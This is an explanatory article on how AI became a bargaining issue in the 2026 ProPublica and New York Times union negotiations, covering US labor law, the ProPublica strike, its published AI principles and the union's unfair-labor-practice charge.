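# Artificial intelligence in the ProPublica and New York Times union negotiations of 2026

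## How newsroom contracts are negotiated and what they can say about AI

In 2026 the use of artificial intelligence became a central dispute in contract talks at ProPublica and The New York Times. ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative outlet in New York, was negotiating its first union contract. Its staff picketed in February, struck for a day in April and ratified an agreement on July 31. The Times newsroom's contract expired at the end of February, and the two sides were still arguing over AI in September. Both staffs belong to the NewsGuild, the main US union of news workers, which is part of the Communications Workers of America (CWA).

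The unions and employers disagreed in part about what AI should do in a newsroom. Much of their argument was about whether to put the rules in a policy, which managers write and can change, or in a contract (a collective bargaining agreement), which binds employer and union for a fixed number of years. Labor law governs that difference, as well as when staff may strike and when an employer may impose its own terms.

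### What newsrooms use AI for

Newsrooms use AI mostly for routine tasks. The Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026) surveyed 280 editors, chief executives and digital executives in 51 countries and territories. Some 64% rated back-end automation, such as transcription, copyediting help and tagging, as very important to their business, compared with 44% for coding and product development and 29% for newsgathering. Reporters' habits look similar. In Press Gazette's *How journalists are using AI in 2026* (2026), only 21% of respondents used no AI tools, down from 33% a year earlier. The most common uses were brainstorming angles and interview questions (48%), research and fact-checking (43%), and transcribing or summarizing interviews (41%).

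A few newsrooms also use AI in the reporting and writing itself. After the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, Times journalists used AI to transcribe thousands of podcasts and videos and trace the narratives that had built Kirk's movement. According to the Reuters Institute, this took two weeks, while similar investigations had taken a year or more. Bauder, who covers media for the Associated Press, reported in *More complex by the day* (2026) that some reporters at The Plain Dealer in Cleveland now collect quotes and information and feed them into a computer, which writes the story for a human to edit. Bauder also listed some failures. Bloomberg corrected several AI-generated summaries within a year, and the technology site Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated quotes.

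AI has caused few newsroom job losses so far. Two-thirds of the executives in the Reuters Institute's survey said it had not cut any roles. Those managers were describing their own decisions, but four union representatives in the United States, Greece and the Philippines, interviewed for the Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall*, also knew of no member whom AI had replaced. The representatives broadly accepted AI for transcription, translation and summarizing large datasets, but objected when managers automated the writing or put a reporter's name on the result.

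### Who bargains, and about what

A union negotiates for a bargaining unit, the group of employees it represents in one set of talks. One company can have several units. The Times's journalists and its technology staff, for example, bargain separately. Employees in the unit take part in the negotiations. Isaac Aronow, an associate editor on the games team, is a member of the Times newsroom's bargaining committee, according to *Fighting the Machine* (2026), in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR).

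The National Labor Relations Act sets the rules for bargaining, and a federal agency, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), enforces them. Once employees have chosen a union, both sides must meet at reasonable times and bargain in good faith, which the NLRB's *Employer/Union Rights and Obligations* describes as an open mind and a sincere desire to reach agreement. Neither side has to make a concession, and the talks can lawfully end without a deal. But refusing to bargain is an unfair labor practice, a breach of federal labor law, and the other side can file a charge with the NLRB. An employer also commits an unfair labor practice if it refuses to hand over information relevant to the talks. The duty to share information could matter a good deal with AI, since a union would struggle to bargain over a tool it didn't know about.

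The duty to bargain covers wages, hours and working conditions, which lawyers call mandatory subjects. An employer can decide on its own to change the "scope and direction" of the business, but it must still bargain over the effects on staff. The NLRB's *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative* warns that it may be legally difficult to tell such a change from a mandatory subject.

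AI does not fall clearly on either side of that line. In *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI*, the NewsGuild takes the position that using AI to do the bargaining unit's work is a mandatory subject. Under the NLRB's guidance, subcontracting that merely replaces one group of workers with another on the same work does not count as a change of scope and direction. A union can argue that replacing reporters with software is much the same. An employer can answer that software is not a group of workers, and that a new publishing system is the kind of operational change owners make alone. News publishers can also invoke an exception for editorial control, which comes up in the ProPublica dispute.

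### First contracts, renewals and expiry

A union negotiating a first contract has no earlier agreement to build on, and the talks can take years. Staff at Forbes ratified their first contract on September 1, 2026, four years after they unionized, according to the NewsGuild's *Forbes Union wins first contract four years after unionizing* (2026); the unit has close to 90 members. ProPublica's staff had been bargaining for more than two years when they walked out in April.

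During those years the employer cannot freely change working conditions. NLRB v. Katz (1962), as summarized by Justia, a free law library, involved an employer that changed sick leave and raised wages while it was negotiating over them. The Supreme Court held that a unilateral change, one made without the bargaining the law requires, is illegal even if the employer meant no harm, because it circumvents the duty to negotiate. Federal appeals judges, in an opinion on the legal database Midpage, read Katz as requiring employers to preserve the status quo throughout talks on a first contract. A newsroom that introduces an AI tool or rule during such talks therefore risks a charge. Exceptions include changes too minor to need bargaining and cases where the union has clearly given up its right to bargain.

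A renewal starts from the old contract. The side that wants to change it gives 60 days' written notice and then notifies federal mediators. If the contract expires before the two sides agree on a new one, most of its terms stay in force. Andrew Strom, a union lawyer, gives a homely example in *The Third Circuit Reminds Us Why Courts Should Defer to Agencies*: an employer that owed its workers ten sick days a year under the contract still owes them ten afterward. The NLRB's *Collective bargaining rights* has the exceptions:

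- the promise not to strike or lock staff out
- the arbitration clause, under which an outside arbitrator settles disputes over the contract
- the management-rights clause, which reserves certain decisions to the employer
- union-security terms, which concern membership and dues

An AI clause on working conditions would ordinarily survive the contract's expiration, though its wording can matter. Strom describes a Pittsburgh Post-Gazette contract that guaranteed pressmen and paperhandlers five shifts a week until "March 31, 2017," the day the contract expired. The company later laid off two of them. The NLRB ruled that the guarantee continued because the union had never clearly waived it. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, instead applied ordinary rules of contract interpretation and sided with the company. Strom thinks the court was wrong, and New York is outside its jurisdiction,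 but a union still has good reason to leave an end date out of an AI clause.

When a contract expires, staff also regain their strongest source of leverage, the ability to strike. While a no-strike clause is in force, an employer can fire people who break it, unless they are protesting certain unfair labor practices. Once the clause lapses, staff can usually strike for better terms. According to the NLRB's *NLRA and the Right to Strike*, the employer cannot fire these "economic strikers" but can replace them in some circumstances. It can neither fire nor permanently replace staff who strike over an unfair labor practice. The board has also held that the law does not protect a plan to strike, return to work and strike again, which limits unions that prefer short walkouts.

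### Impasse

In labor law, an impasse is the point at which further bargaining would be futile. The employer may then put its last offer into effect without the union's consent, including any terms on AI. News reports often use the word more loosely, for any deadlock.

After an impasse, the employer may impose only terms it had already offered. It may not force an impasse by insisting on something outside the mandatory subjects of bargaining, such as which jobs belong in the unit. A union that thinks the talks had not reached an impasse can file a charge with the NLRB, which then decides based on the history of the negotiations and what both sides understood at the time.

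The Post-Gazette's dispute with its journalists' union is a cautionary case for both employers and unions. On June 12, 2020 the company sent the union its "last, best, and final offer." The two sides exchanged letters disputing whether they had reached impasse, and on July 27 the company declared one and imposed its terms, according to the court record on file at the Supreme Court (2026). The union filed a charge two days later. The NLRB found that the company had bargained in bad faith and had unlawfully declared impasse and imposed its proposals, and an appeals court enforced that decision in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pittsburgh Newspaper Loses at Top Court, Announces Closure*. On October 5, 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal. The journalists won, but the dispute took six years and included a three-year strike. The company owes current and former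 staff millions of dollars, according to a union press release, CWA's *Post-Gazette Union-Busters Hit Dead End at Supreme Court*.

### Two routes of enforcement

A union with a contract in force can file a grievance, a formal complaint that the employer broke the contract. If the two sides cannot settle it, the grievance usually goes to an arbitrator, whose ruling binds both. CWA's *It's in Your Contract* describes this power as the purpose of bargaining over AI, and cites an arbitration over AI tools that the union at Politico won. Once the contract and its arbitration clause expire, the union generally cannot take new disputes to arbitration. Staff still waiting for a first contract do not have this grievance and arbitration process.

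A union can file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) even without a contract, because the charge alleges that the employer broke federal labor law. Agents gather evidence and a regional director weighs it, typically within 7 to 14 weeks, according to the NLRB's *Investigate Charges*. Most charges end in that period because the parties settle, the union withdraws the charge, or the director dismisses it. If the charge has merit and the parties don't settle, the agency issues a complaint and the case goes to an administrative law judge. The NLRB can seek back pay or reinstatement and ask a court for an injunction, but it cannot impose fines or write an AI clause into a contract. It can order an employer to resume bargaining, but the employer can still reject the union's proposals.

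Filing charges with the labor board has also become less attractive to unions. Because it has a backlog and too few staff, the agency now leaves new charges on an unassigned list until the filing party sends supporting documents, and it may dismiss a charge if none arrive within two weeks, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Hold Up Labor Board Implementing New Screening Procedures for Charges*. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed a third Republican member, and Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* predicted that the board would start to reconsider pro-union precedents.

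### An AI policy and an AI clause

Managers at a hypothetical newspaper promise that an editor will read every AI-written summary before publication. A year later, the paper is short of editors and the managers drop the check.

If a paper promises an editor's check only in its AI policy, managers can drop the check by rewriting the policy. The union can file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), but it would first have to show that the check was a working condition the paper had to bargain over. If the promise is in an AI clause of the union contract, managers need the union's consent to drop it. If they drop it without consent, the union can file a grievance, and an arbitrator can order the check restored for as long as the contract runs. Staff without a union have only the policy to rely on, and nearly 90% of the US workforce has no union, according to Axios' *Inside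 the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026).

Managers at both newsrooms said they preferred policies to contract language because the technology moves too fast. Tyson Evans, ProPublica's chief product and brand officer, told Bauder that the outlet should not "freeze editorial decisions" by writing them into a multiyear agreement. The Times's editorial principles already ruled out generative AI without human guidance and review, CJR found, yet in April the company was reluctant to put the same rule in a contract. The worry is fair, since three years, the length of the Forbes contract, is a long time in AI. But a contract is less rigid than the argument implies, because employer and union can amend it whenever both agree, although managers can't change it alone.

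### What a clause can cover

The first AI clauses in NewsGuild contracts date from 2023, and dozens of contracts now have them. The main kinds, some of them still only union demands in many newsrooms, are these:

- Notice: the employer tells the union before it introduces an AI tool.
- Consultation: managers discuss AI with the union, often in a joint committee.
- Human review: a person oversees or checks what the tool produces.
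- Disclosure: the outlet tells readers when it has used AI.
- Byline removal: reporters can take their names off stories that involved AI.
- Right to refuse: staff can decline to use a tool.
- Job protection: the employer may not lay staff off because of AI, or owes them extra severance if it does.
- Voice and likeness: the employer needs an employee's consent to make a digital replica.
- Monitoring: the contract limits the use of AI to watch, rate or discipline staff.
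- Licensing revenue: staff get a share of what AI companies pay for the outlet's work.

Unions in other industries share some of these priorities. Those negotiating contracts in spring 2026 were prioritizing protection from mass AI layoffs and overly broad surveillance, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Pushes AI Protections in Work Contracts* (2026).

These provisions differ considerably in strength. Notice requirements and committees let the union give its views but leave the decision with managers, which is why staff at EdSource, a California education outlet, demanded in April that generative AI tools also require union approval. A right to refuse a tool is stronger when the contract also has a just-cause rule, which requires the employer to show sufficient reason before disciplining or dismissing anyone.

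Human review is hard to define. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism think tank, favors requiring it but asked Bauder whether a chatbot that answers readers' questions really has a human editor. On disclosure, Benjamin Toff of the University of Minnesota told Bauder that a vast majority of American news consumers consider it very important for newsrooms to say when AI has written a story or edited a photograph, but that they trust an outlet's stories less after it does so.

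## ProPublica: from the February picket to the April strike

ProPublica's staff formed their union before AI was much of an issue there. The company voluntarily recognized the ProPublica Guild in the summer of 2023. NewsGuild of New York's strike announcement, *ON STRIKE* (2026), gives the month as August. Talks on a first contract began in December 2023. The bargaining unit has about 150 members, including reporters, copy editors, developers, videographers, fundraisers and communications staff.

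Generative AI was not a major part of the Guild's launch statement, according to The Objective's *Workers at nation's largest investigative newsroom, ProPublica, go on strike*. ProPublica then began testing the technology, and in 2025 it joined the Lenfest Institute's AI fellowship program with a project on whether AI could sort reader tips and route them to the right people. Reporters also used AI to find where nonprofits had removed language about diversity from their public statements. For an investigation of cuts at federal health agencies, they used it to group types of job, then checked every one by hand. *Support ProPublica Guild, ready to strike for AI safeguards* (Tucker, 2026) quotes a letter to ProPublica's managers in which Jon Schleuss, the NewsGuild's president, cited both uses of AI as ethical.

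Agnel Philip, a data reporter who chairs the Guild unit, told the Columbia Journalism Review that ProPublica had been conservative with AI so far. The Guild had no AI scandal at ProPublica to point to, but the staff wanted a say in how the newsroom would use AI in the future.

On February 11, 2026, after two years of talks, about 140 ProPublica employees stopped work for one hour, according to Hell Gate's *ProPublica Workers Demand Accountability*. The union called this a practice picket and held others outside the company's offices in Washington, Chicago and Austin. Members also overwhelmingly pledged to strike if they could not get a satisfactory agreement, a union spokeswoman told Bauder. They did not yet have a contract, so they were not bound by a no-strike clause.

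### The AI demands

Most of the Guild's AI demands go back to 2025, when 17 nonprofit newsroom unions, ProPublica's among them, pressed for a common set of guardrails under the slogan "news not slop." (Slop is slang for low-quality AI-generated material.) They drew on the contracts at two other nonprofits, Grist and CalMatters. The Objective listed the guardrails:

- no layoffs over generative AI
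- a right to keep bargaining over how the newsroom introduces it
- a policy on editorial integrity and disclosure
- no surveillance of how staff use AI tools
- union consent, and compensation, before an outlet licenses published work for AI training

NewsGuild-CWA's *STANDING UP TO PROTECT JOURNALISM FROM AI SLOP* (2025) announced a national campaign with the same slogan among the union's 27,000 members. The campaign opened on December 1 with a week of rallies, leafleting and social media posts. In a statement for the launch, Mark Olalde, an environment reporter on ProPublica's bargaining committee, said that AI could support reporters' work, but that no tool could fully weigh the ethics of a story or relate to the people in it through lived experience.

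In the ProPublica talks, the Guild's first AI demand was a contract article that would bar the company from laying anyone off because it had adopted AI. The union could then take a layoff to arbitration and ask for the job back. But it would have to persuade the arbitrator that AI was the reason for the layoff, and a company short of money can usually cite another reason.

The Guild also wanted a say in how, why and when ProPublica adopted AI, Olalde told Poynter (2026). One proposal was to bargain over AI issues as they arose. Management rejected it, according to *The Journalists Striking Over AI* (Muldowney, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on an interview Olalde gave to Nieman Reports. The proposal partly addressed management's complaint that contract language goes stale, because it would have required the two sides to talk without setting the rules in advance. However, managers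 would have had to negotiate each time they wanted to do something new.

Olalde said the third demand, a right to refuse, would let staff decline a particular tool without facing discipline if they believed in good faith that it would introduce factual errors, slow down their work or break the company's own ethical guidelines. This is narrower than a general right to opt out of AI. The union at Inside Higher Ed came closer to winning that general right, since journalists there do not have to use AI to complete their work, according to posts by NewsGuild-CWA (2025). But the slower-work condition is broad, because almost any new software slows people down at first. The right to refuse does not appear among the 17 unions' guardrails as The Objective listed them, so the ProPublica Guild may have added it itself.

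The union's last demand was that ProPublica tell the public when it had used AI to produce a story (Sato, 2026, *Unionized ProPublica staff are on strike over AI, layoffs, and wages*). ProPublica had published an AI policy in March, under which journalists review any work done with AI and the outlet discloses it to readers. Olalde told the Washington Post's Scott that the union agreed with the policy's principles but wanted them in the contract (*ProPublica journalists go on strike partly over use of AI*).

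The reason Olalde gave Sato was that people generally agreed ProPublica did not use AI to write or to create photos and videos "at this point," but the company had put little in writing beyond what was on its website. Although readers could take the policy as a promise, staff read it as a description of current practice, which managers could revise.

Members had different views of AI. Katie Campbell, another Guild member, told Sato that some saw it as a way to automate tedious tasks and free up time for bigger things. Others were uneasy about software that took over work people did better. Kirsten Berg, a reporter who picketed in Washington, told Scott that she had faith the company was not trying to replace reporters with AI. Her view was compatible with the Guild's case, because the union was asking for rules that would still hold if the people running ProPublica changed.

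### Just cause, seniority and pay

AI was one of several issues, and for some members it may not have been the main one. NewsGuild-CWA's *Unionized staff at ProPublica vote to strike* (2026), which announced the strike vote in March, listed three complaints against management, with job security first, AI second and wages third. The strike announcement on April 8 listed AI first. Nothing in the reporting suggests that the talks on job security had gone better in the meantime, but AI was the newer grievance and was attracting press coverage.

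For job security, the Guild wanted a just-cause rule and seniority protections in layoffs. Just cause would support a right to refuse an AI tool, and seniority rules would apply to any layoff, so the union would not have to prove that AI caused it. Olalde acknowledged to Poynter that ProPublica had never had layoffs but called them a "reality of modern journalism," especially as the industry turned to AI.

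The pay dispute had less to do with technology. The union wanted raises that kept up with the cost of living. Business staff tended to earn less than journalists, and many had to live in New York City. Reporters on local teams tended to earn less than national reporters. Jeremy Kohler, who traveled from St. Louis to picket in Chicago, spoke to The Objective first about pay gaps between teams and regions, and later about AI.

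Both sides said their proposals were standard. Jeff Ernsthausen, the Guild's secretary, called its demands "very basic, very standard union protections." A company spokesperson told Poynter that ProPublica's proposals on other issues, including just cause, mirrored the contracts at The Atlantic and The New Yorker. TheWrap's *ProPublica Union Launches 24-Hour Walkout After AI Talks Stymie Contract Negotiations* reported that the company also compared its proposals to The New York Times.

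ProPublica and its union could both have been right about whether management had offered just cause, because employers can offer the rule with exceptions. The old contract at the Democrat and Chronicle, a newspaper in Rochester, New York, had an "editorial exception" that would have let managers dismiss people over their performance without arbitration, according to NewsGuild-CWA's *Rochester Democrat & Chronicle and Canandaigua Daily Messenger Journalists Win New Contract*.

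AI clauses were spreading quickly but were not yet standard. When the ProPublica staff held their practice picket, 57 of the NewsGuild's 283 contracts, or one in five, mentioned AI, Schleuss told Bauder. The number had been 43 the previous September, according to Nieman Lab's *ProPublica newsroom strike over AI* (2026), and by late July it was between 85 and 90, Schleuss told Axios. Olalde preferred to compare ProPublica with other nonprofits, and said Grist and CalMatters had agreed to stronger protections. To Olalde, ProPublica's positions on AI and job protection looked more like those of USA Today Co., the newspaper chain formerly called Gannett, where Olalde had once helped organize a union. But Olalde said ProPublica was not fighting the union in the same way on wages and benefits.

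### Management's case

Alexis Stephens, ProPublica's communications director, told Scott that the outlet had never laid anyone off in its 18 years. Managers also said that its pay and benefits already exceeded those of many other news organizations.

Management's main argument against an AI clause was that it was "too soon to know exactly how AI will affect our work," as Stephens said in a statement that most of the strike coverage carried. The company did not want to make promises it could not responsibly keep, and preferred to explore how AI could give reporters more room for investigation. Tyson Evans, the product and brand chief, told CJR that managers did not think the contract was a useful place for explicit guarantees of any kind, because it would run for several years.

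The company did promise not to use AI to create digital replicas of employees' work, and it proposed larger severance packages for anyone who lost a job to AI, which Evans called an "unlikely event." The NewsGuild contract at Politico already provides higher severance for AI-related layoffs, according to the Reuters Institute. The NewsGuild has described enhanced severance, combined with retraining and transfers, as one way its contracts deal with job losses.

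Extra severance lets managers decide whether to replace a person with software, provided they pay for it, while a ban prevents them from doing so at least until the contract expires. Both raise the awkward question of whether AI caused a layoff, but the answer matters less with severance.

The argument from uncertainty works better against clauses that permit or forbid particular uses of AI than against a ban on AI layoffs. Nobody in 2026 could list the tools a newsroom would be using in 2029, so rules about particular uses could become outdated, but a ban on layoffs does not depend on such a list. A nonprofit's managers could still reasonably hesitate over the ban, because it would oblige ProPublica to keep paying people whose work software had taken over, whatever happened to its donations. The company's clean record was a reason for staff to trust it, but also a reason for the company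 to sign, because if AI layoffs were as unlikely as Evans said, the guarantee would probably have cost very little.

### What AI had done to newsroom jobs by then

Neither side could point to many journalists who had lost their jobs to AI. The Reuters Institute had found few or no such cases in its survey of news executives and its interviews with union representatives. The examples that came up during the ProPublica dispute were more ambiguous.

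Two days before the strike, the Associated Press was in the news for planning to cut less than 5% of its staff. According to the Reuters Institute, the AP's union said that more than 120 people had received buyout offers just as the company announced a turn toward AI and video. The union also accused the AP of ignoring a request to bargain over AI. AI was plainly part of the strategy behind these cuts, but neither account indicates that software was doing the work of the people who left. The AP case also shows a limit of the ban the ProPublica Guild wanted. The AP union's contract already implies that the company may not use AI to displace staff, but such a clause may not cover buyouts, because employees can decline them.

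AI had changed the job at The Plain Dealer in Cleveland, where software writes up what some reporters gather. Chris Quinn, the editor, defended the arrangement as the best use of limited resources, and complained in print about a recent graduate who had turned down a job offer after learning that AI was bad for journalism. This may be the more worrying example for a union, even without layoffs, because a reporter who no longer writes has lost much of the craft and probably some bargaining power. A ban on AI layoffs would not address that, but the demands for a say in adoption and for a right to refuse might.

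A third kind of evidence comes from Fortune magazine, where AI-assisted stories brought in nearly 20% of web traffic in the second half of 2025. A single journalist, Nick Lichtenberg, wrote most of them, according to a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026). He had produced more than 600 stories this way. A publisher that gets so much from one person may hire fewer others, and unfilled jobs do not count as layoffs. A few unions have anticipated this. The New Republic's contract bars the magazine from laying people off because of AI and from using AI to fill vacant positions.

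Most newsroom cuts have had causes other than AI. The Democrat and Chronicle had 86 newsroom employees in 2011 and 21 in the spring of 2024, according to Rochester Business Journal's *Striking Rochester D&C journalists demand 'living wage' from Gannett* (2024). OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so generative AI can explain little of that decline. In Austin, Texas, the American-Statesman lost a quarter of its newsroom in three years, partly because of low wages, and its owner wanted to replace the local copy desk with a regional one.

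As of April 2026, managers were right that AI had eliminated few newsroom jobs, and it had eliminated none at ProPublica. The Guild had a stronger case that AI would change the nature of the work, as it was already doing elsewhere. It could also argue that a contract covers the next few years. Alex Mahadevan of Poynter told Bauder that AI would eliminate some newsroom jobs and that new ones would appear. If so, a union negotiating its first contract would want protections in place before that happened.

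### The vote and the strike

On March 20 the union announced that its members had authorized a strike. Turnout was 99%, and 92% of those who voted said yes. They authorized five days of strikes in total, and the bargaining committee could decide when to use them.

On Monday, April 6, the union filed a charge with the NLRB over the AI policy, which it said the company had imposed without bargaining. Schleuss's letter went to the company the next day, and on Wednesday, April 8, about 150 people walked out for 24 hours. In New York they picketed from nine to five around Scabby the Rat, the inflatable rodent that American unions bring to labor disputes. They chanted "Bad contracts make poor journalism!" according to Hell Gate's *ProPublica's One-Day Strike Against AI*. There were also pickets in Chicago and Washington. The gatherings were small, with about two dozen people at the New York headquarters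 by Nieman Lab's count and a dozen in Washington by Scott's.

The union also declared a "digital picket line," asking readers to stay off ProPublica's website and social media for the day and not to click on its stories elsewhere. Tucker, who edits a labor news site in Washington State, had promised to leave ProPublica's articles out of the site's daily email to thousands of readers during a strike. Guild members due to speak at an online ProPublica event that day stayed away. By the next morning, a petition supporting the Guild had about 4,200 signatures, according to Nieman Lab's April report, which Slashdot's *First US Newsroom Strike For AI Protections Staged by ProPublica's Journalists* quoted at length.

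An investigative newsroom that spends months on a story loses little output in a day, so the strike probably put pressure on management mainly through publicity. The dispute over AI helped draw attention, and a walkout over seniority rules at a nonprofit would have drawn far less.

Some strikers carried signs that read "On ULP Strike," meaning a strike over an unfair labor practice. An employer may not permanently replace workers in such a strike. The charge the Guild had filed two days earlier gave it a basis for claiming that protection, but the claim would hold only if the company had broken the law.

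The union had four authorized strike days left but announced no further dates. A series of short strikes would have risked losing legal protection. Susan DeCarava, president of the NewsGuild of New York, told The Objective that the union would not go away until it had a contract.

### Was it the first strike over AI?

Many reports called the ProPublica walkout a first, but they disagreed on what kind. Muldowney wrote that ProPublica's staff were the first journalists to take strike action over AI provisions. Tucker had written the day before that a walkout would be the first newsroom strike over AI in the United States. The Objective called it the first US work stoppage "in part" over generative AI guardrails. Nieman Lab was more cautious in April, calling it the first time a major US newsroom had gone on strike partly to demand protection from AI-related layoffs. Bauder wrote before the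 vote that a ProPublica strike was believed to be the first in the news business in which AI was the chief sticking point.

The claim is doubtful without the word "US," because Italy's main journalists' union also called two days of strikes in spring 2026 over publishers' refusal to accept basic rules on AI.

The difficulty within the United States is that journalists at two Gannett newspapers, the Democrat and Chronicle in Rochester and the American-Statesman in Austin, struck in April 2024, when a total solar eclipse passed over both cities. Poynter (2024) reported that both unions wanted protection against the use of AI to replace journalists' jobs. Justin Murphy, the Rochester union's vice chair, named AI and wages as unresolved issues on the first day of the strike, according to MediaPost's *Workers At Rochester Paper Go On Strike*.

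On April 24 the union in the Rochester strike found that Gannett's new contract draft had dropped a limit on AI, according to Digiday's *Gannett's new contract language around AI unsettles local union*. An earlier draft had allowed the company to use AI for news content that was supplementary to local reporting "and is not a replacement for it." The new draft also let Gannett modify its AI ethics policy "from time to time." That same day, after 19 days on strike, the union's members decided to return to work without a contract. They said the company had changed contract language without their agreement and that they had lost faith in its negotiators, according to WXXI News' *Unionized journalists at the Democrat and Chronicle will return to work* (2024). The AI clause was very likely among those changes.

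So The Objective's and Muldowney's versions of the claim are both wrong. Two US newsrooms had already struck partly over AI, and one of them stayed out far longer than ProPublica did. There may well have been others. The NewsGuild counted strikes at 85 other newsrooms in the two years before the Rochester contract, and unions had been making AI proposals since at least September 2023, when Poynter (2023) described them as a hot topic in bargaining. When only about two dozen of its contracts mentioned AI, the NewsGuild had already written that members had gone on strike to win such language. One possible case is the Desert Sun in Palm Springs, another Gannett paper, where journalists won AI protections after a strike in March 2024, although the union described that strike as a protest against bad-faith bargaining.

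Still, AI mattered less in Rochester than at ProPublica, where it headed the list of complaints on the day of the strike. NewsGuild-CWA's *Total Eclipse of the News* (2024), the union's announcement of the 2024 Rochester strike, covers low pay, staff cuts and slow negotiations at some length but does not mention AI. The gains the union highlighted when it finally won a contract did not include AI either.

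Nieman Lab's version of the claim depends largely on the word "major." The Rochester unit had 24 members, while ProPublica's had about 150, and ProPublica has won eight Pulitzer Prizes. The word is vague, and it makes a 19-day strike at a local daily count for less than a one-day strike at a famous nonprofit, but with it the claim holds against the Gannett cases. One larger company came close to a strike in April 2024, when the union at Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, called a strike vote partly over AI.

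Bauder's test is harder to apply because no one can measure which sticking point mattered most, and management had also rejected the Guild's terms on job security and pay. The ProPublica strike is most safely described as the first at a large, nationally known US newsroom to have AI as a leading demand.

DeCarava told Nieman Lab on the picket line that the strike would probably not be the last. Less than seven weeks later, on May 26, journalists at four McClatchy newspapers in Washington State held a one-day strike over alleged unfair labor practices (West, 2026, *McClatchy newspaper reporters in Washington strike for higher pay, better AI regulations*). Their union represents 31 people.

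## ProPublica's AI policy and the charge that it was imposed without bargaining

In March 2026, with its contract talks in their third year, ProPublica published a short statement on its use of AI. The company wrote it for readers, under five headings:

- Accountability: journalists are responsible for everything ProPublica publishes. Staff must review any work done with AI, and it has to meet the same editorial standards as everything else.
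- Verification: staff treat AI output as unverified source material and check its facts independently before publication.
- Transparency: ProPublica tells readers when AI has played a "meaningful role" in the reporting of a story.
- Integrity: ProPublica rules out images, audio and video made or altered with AI if they "could mislead our audience." AI tools do not replace journalists' original reporting, analysis and judgment.
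- Privacy and security: sensitive information goes only into secure, trusted systems, and staff take care not to put confidential source documents into public AI tools.

Some of these promises are narrower than they sound. ProPublica ruled out only misleading uses of AI to generate or manipulate photos, video and audio, though TheWrap reported the ban without that limit. An AI illustration with a clear label would probably comply. Disclosure depends on someone deciding that AI's role was meaningful, and the company did not specify who decides or whether transcribing an interview counts.

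ProPublica also did not promise that people would write its stories. A year earlier, ProPublica's Charles Ornstein had told readers that its journalists wrote its stories, newsletters and headlines, as well as the takeaways at the top of longer articles. The 2026 principles seem to let software draft any of these, provided staff review and check the draft.

The principles do not cover layoffs, discipline or staff input, an omission that Mark Olalde of the union's bargaining committee described to Poynter as "a glaring hole." The line about AI not replacing journalists' reporting and judgment comes closest to a job guarantee, but it concerns how ProPublica does journalism, so the company could cut its reporting staff without breaking that promise.

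ProPublica's *Code of Ethics* restates the five principles, mostly as things staff "must" do. Every employee has to read the code once a year and attest in writing that they have, and a lapse can lead to discipline "up to and including dismissal." The AI passage is undated, so it is unclear whether the company added it in March. The penalties matter to the union's legal case because labor law treats a rule that can get someone fired differently from a statement of ideals.

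### How ProPublica uses AI

ProPublica has described its best-known use of AI, an analysis of a database that Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, released in February 2025. The database listed more than 3,400 National Science Foundation grants that he considered "woke." Reporters had one of the models behind ChatGPT read each grant description as an investigative journalist would and explain why someone might have flagged it. Willison's *How ProPublica Uses AI Responsibly in Its Investigations* quotes part of the prompt, which told the model to leave the description blank if the reason was unclear.

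ProPublica wrote in the resulting story that the blanks particularly interested the reporters, presumably because they pointed to grants with no evident political theme. The reporters then read the researchers' full summaries of those grants and many others. A $470,000 study of how mint plants evolved had apparently made the list because its application included the words "diversify" and "female."

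Agnel Philip, who chairs the Guild unit, co-wrote the story and the prompt. Philip told Ornstein that the technology held "a ton of promise" for finding leads but still needed a lot of human supervision.

ProPublica used similar methods in two other investigations. In 2023, working with The Salt Lake Tribune, it used AI to find possible sexual misconduct cases in a large collection of disciplinary reports on Utah mental health professionals. Two reporters checked each result against licensing records. After the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, ProPublica and The Texas Tribune obtained hundreds of hours of recordings, some too graphic for reporters to watch comfortably. The newsrooms transcribed and sorted the recordings with open-source software they hosted themselves, so they did not have to give the material to an outside AI company.

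The plan to sort reader tips raises harder questions. ProPublica said it would hire an engineer for two years to explore whether language models could evaluate, categorize and route tips. The job was part of a program to which OpenAI and Microsoft had each given $5 million in cash and software credits. Reporters checked what the AI found in the investigations, but they may never look at a tip that software ranks low, and the principle of verification before publication does not cover stories that nobody pursues. Tips can also contain confidential information, so the choice of system matters.

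### The charge and management's reply

On April 6, two days before the strike, the union filed its charge with the National Labor Relations Board's Manhattan office. It accused the company of "unilateral implementation of AI policy" beginning March 13, according to The Objective. The NLRB's docket, *Pro Publica* (2026), lists the charge under Section 8(a)(5) of the National Labor Relations Act, which covers employers' refusals to bargain. The union agreed with the principles but objected that the company had not bargained over them first.

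Management told Poynter that it had sent the principles to the union's bargaining committee before publication and that "they offered no meaningful edits." Olalde replied that the union had not been able to change the policy or bargain over it. Both accounts could be accurate, since management could ask for comments on a draft without negotiating over it. In a negotiation, the union could have asked for something the draft lacked, such as limits on discipline.

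The reply would still matter legally. An employer must give notice and an opportunity to bargain, and a union that ignores a real opportunity weakens its case. Much would depend on how long the committee had the text and whether managers were willing to change it. But the union had already made proposals on AI, so management could hardly argue that the union had shown no interest in bargaining over it.

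### The rule against unilateral change

The union's case rests on the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *National Labor Relations Board v. Katz et al* (1962), which bars unilateral changes during negotiations. Its reasoning helps explain how a union could object to a policy its members liked.

The employer in Katz, a steel fabricator, had cut paid sick leave from ten days a year to five but let employees carry over more unused days. Some employees might have seen this as a loss and others as an improvement, but the court thought it damaged the negotiations either way. If employees liked the change, the company had given away something it could have traded. If they were divided, their negotiators might have become vague about sick leave to avoid offending either group. ProPublica's staff liked the AI principles, but once the company had published them, it could no longer offer them as a concession.

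ProPublica could answer that nothing had changed. Its journalists were already checking AI output in 2025, and the principles arguably just wrote that practice down. In Katz, the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about merit raises that followed the company's long-standing practice of regular reviews. Managers had so much discretion over the raises that the union could not tell whether they had departed from past practice. A disclosure rule that depends on what counts as "meaningful" also leaves managers some discretion.

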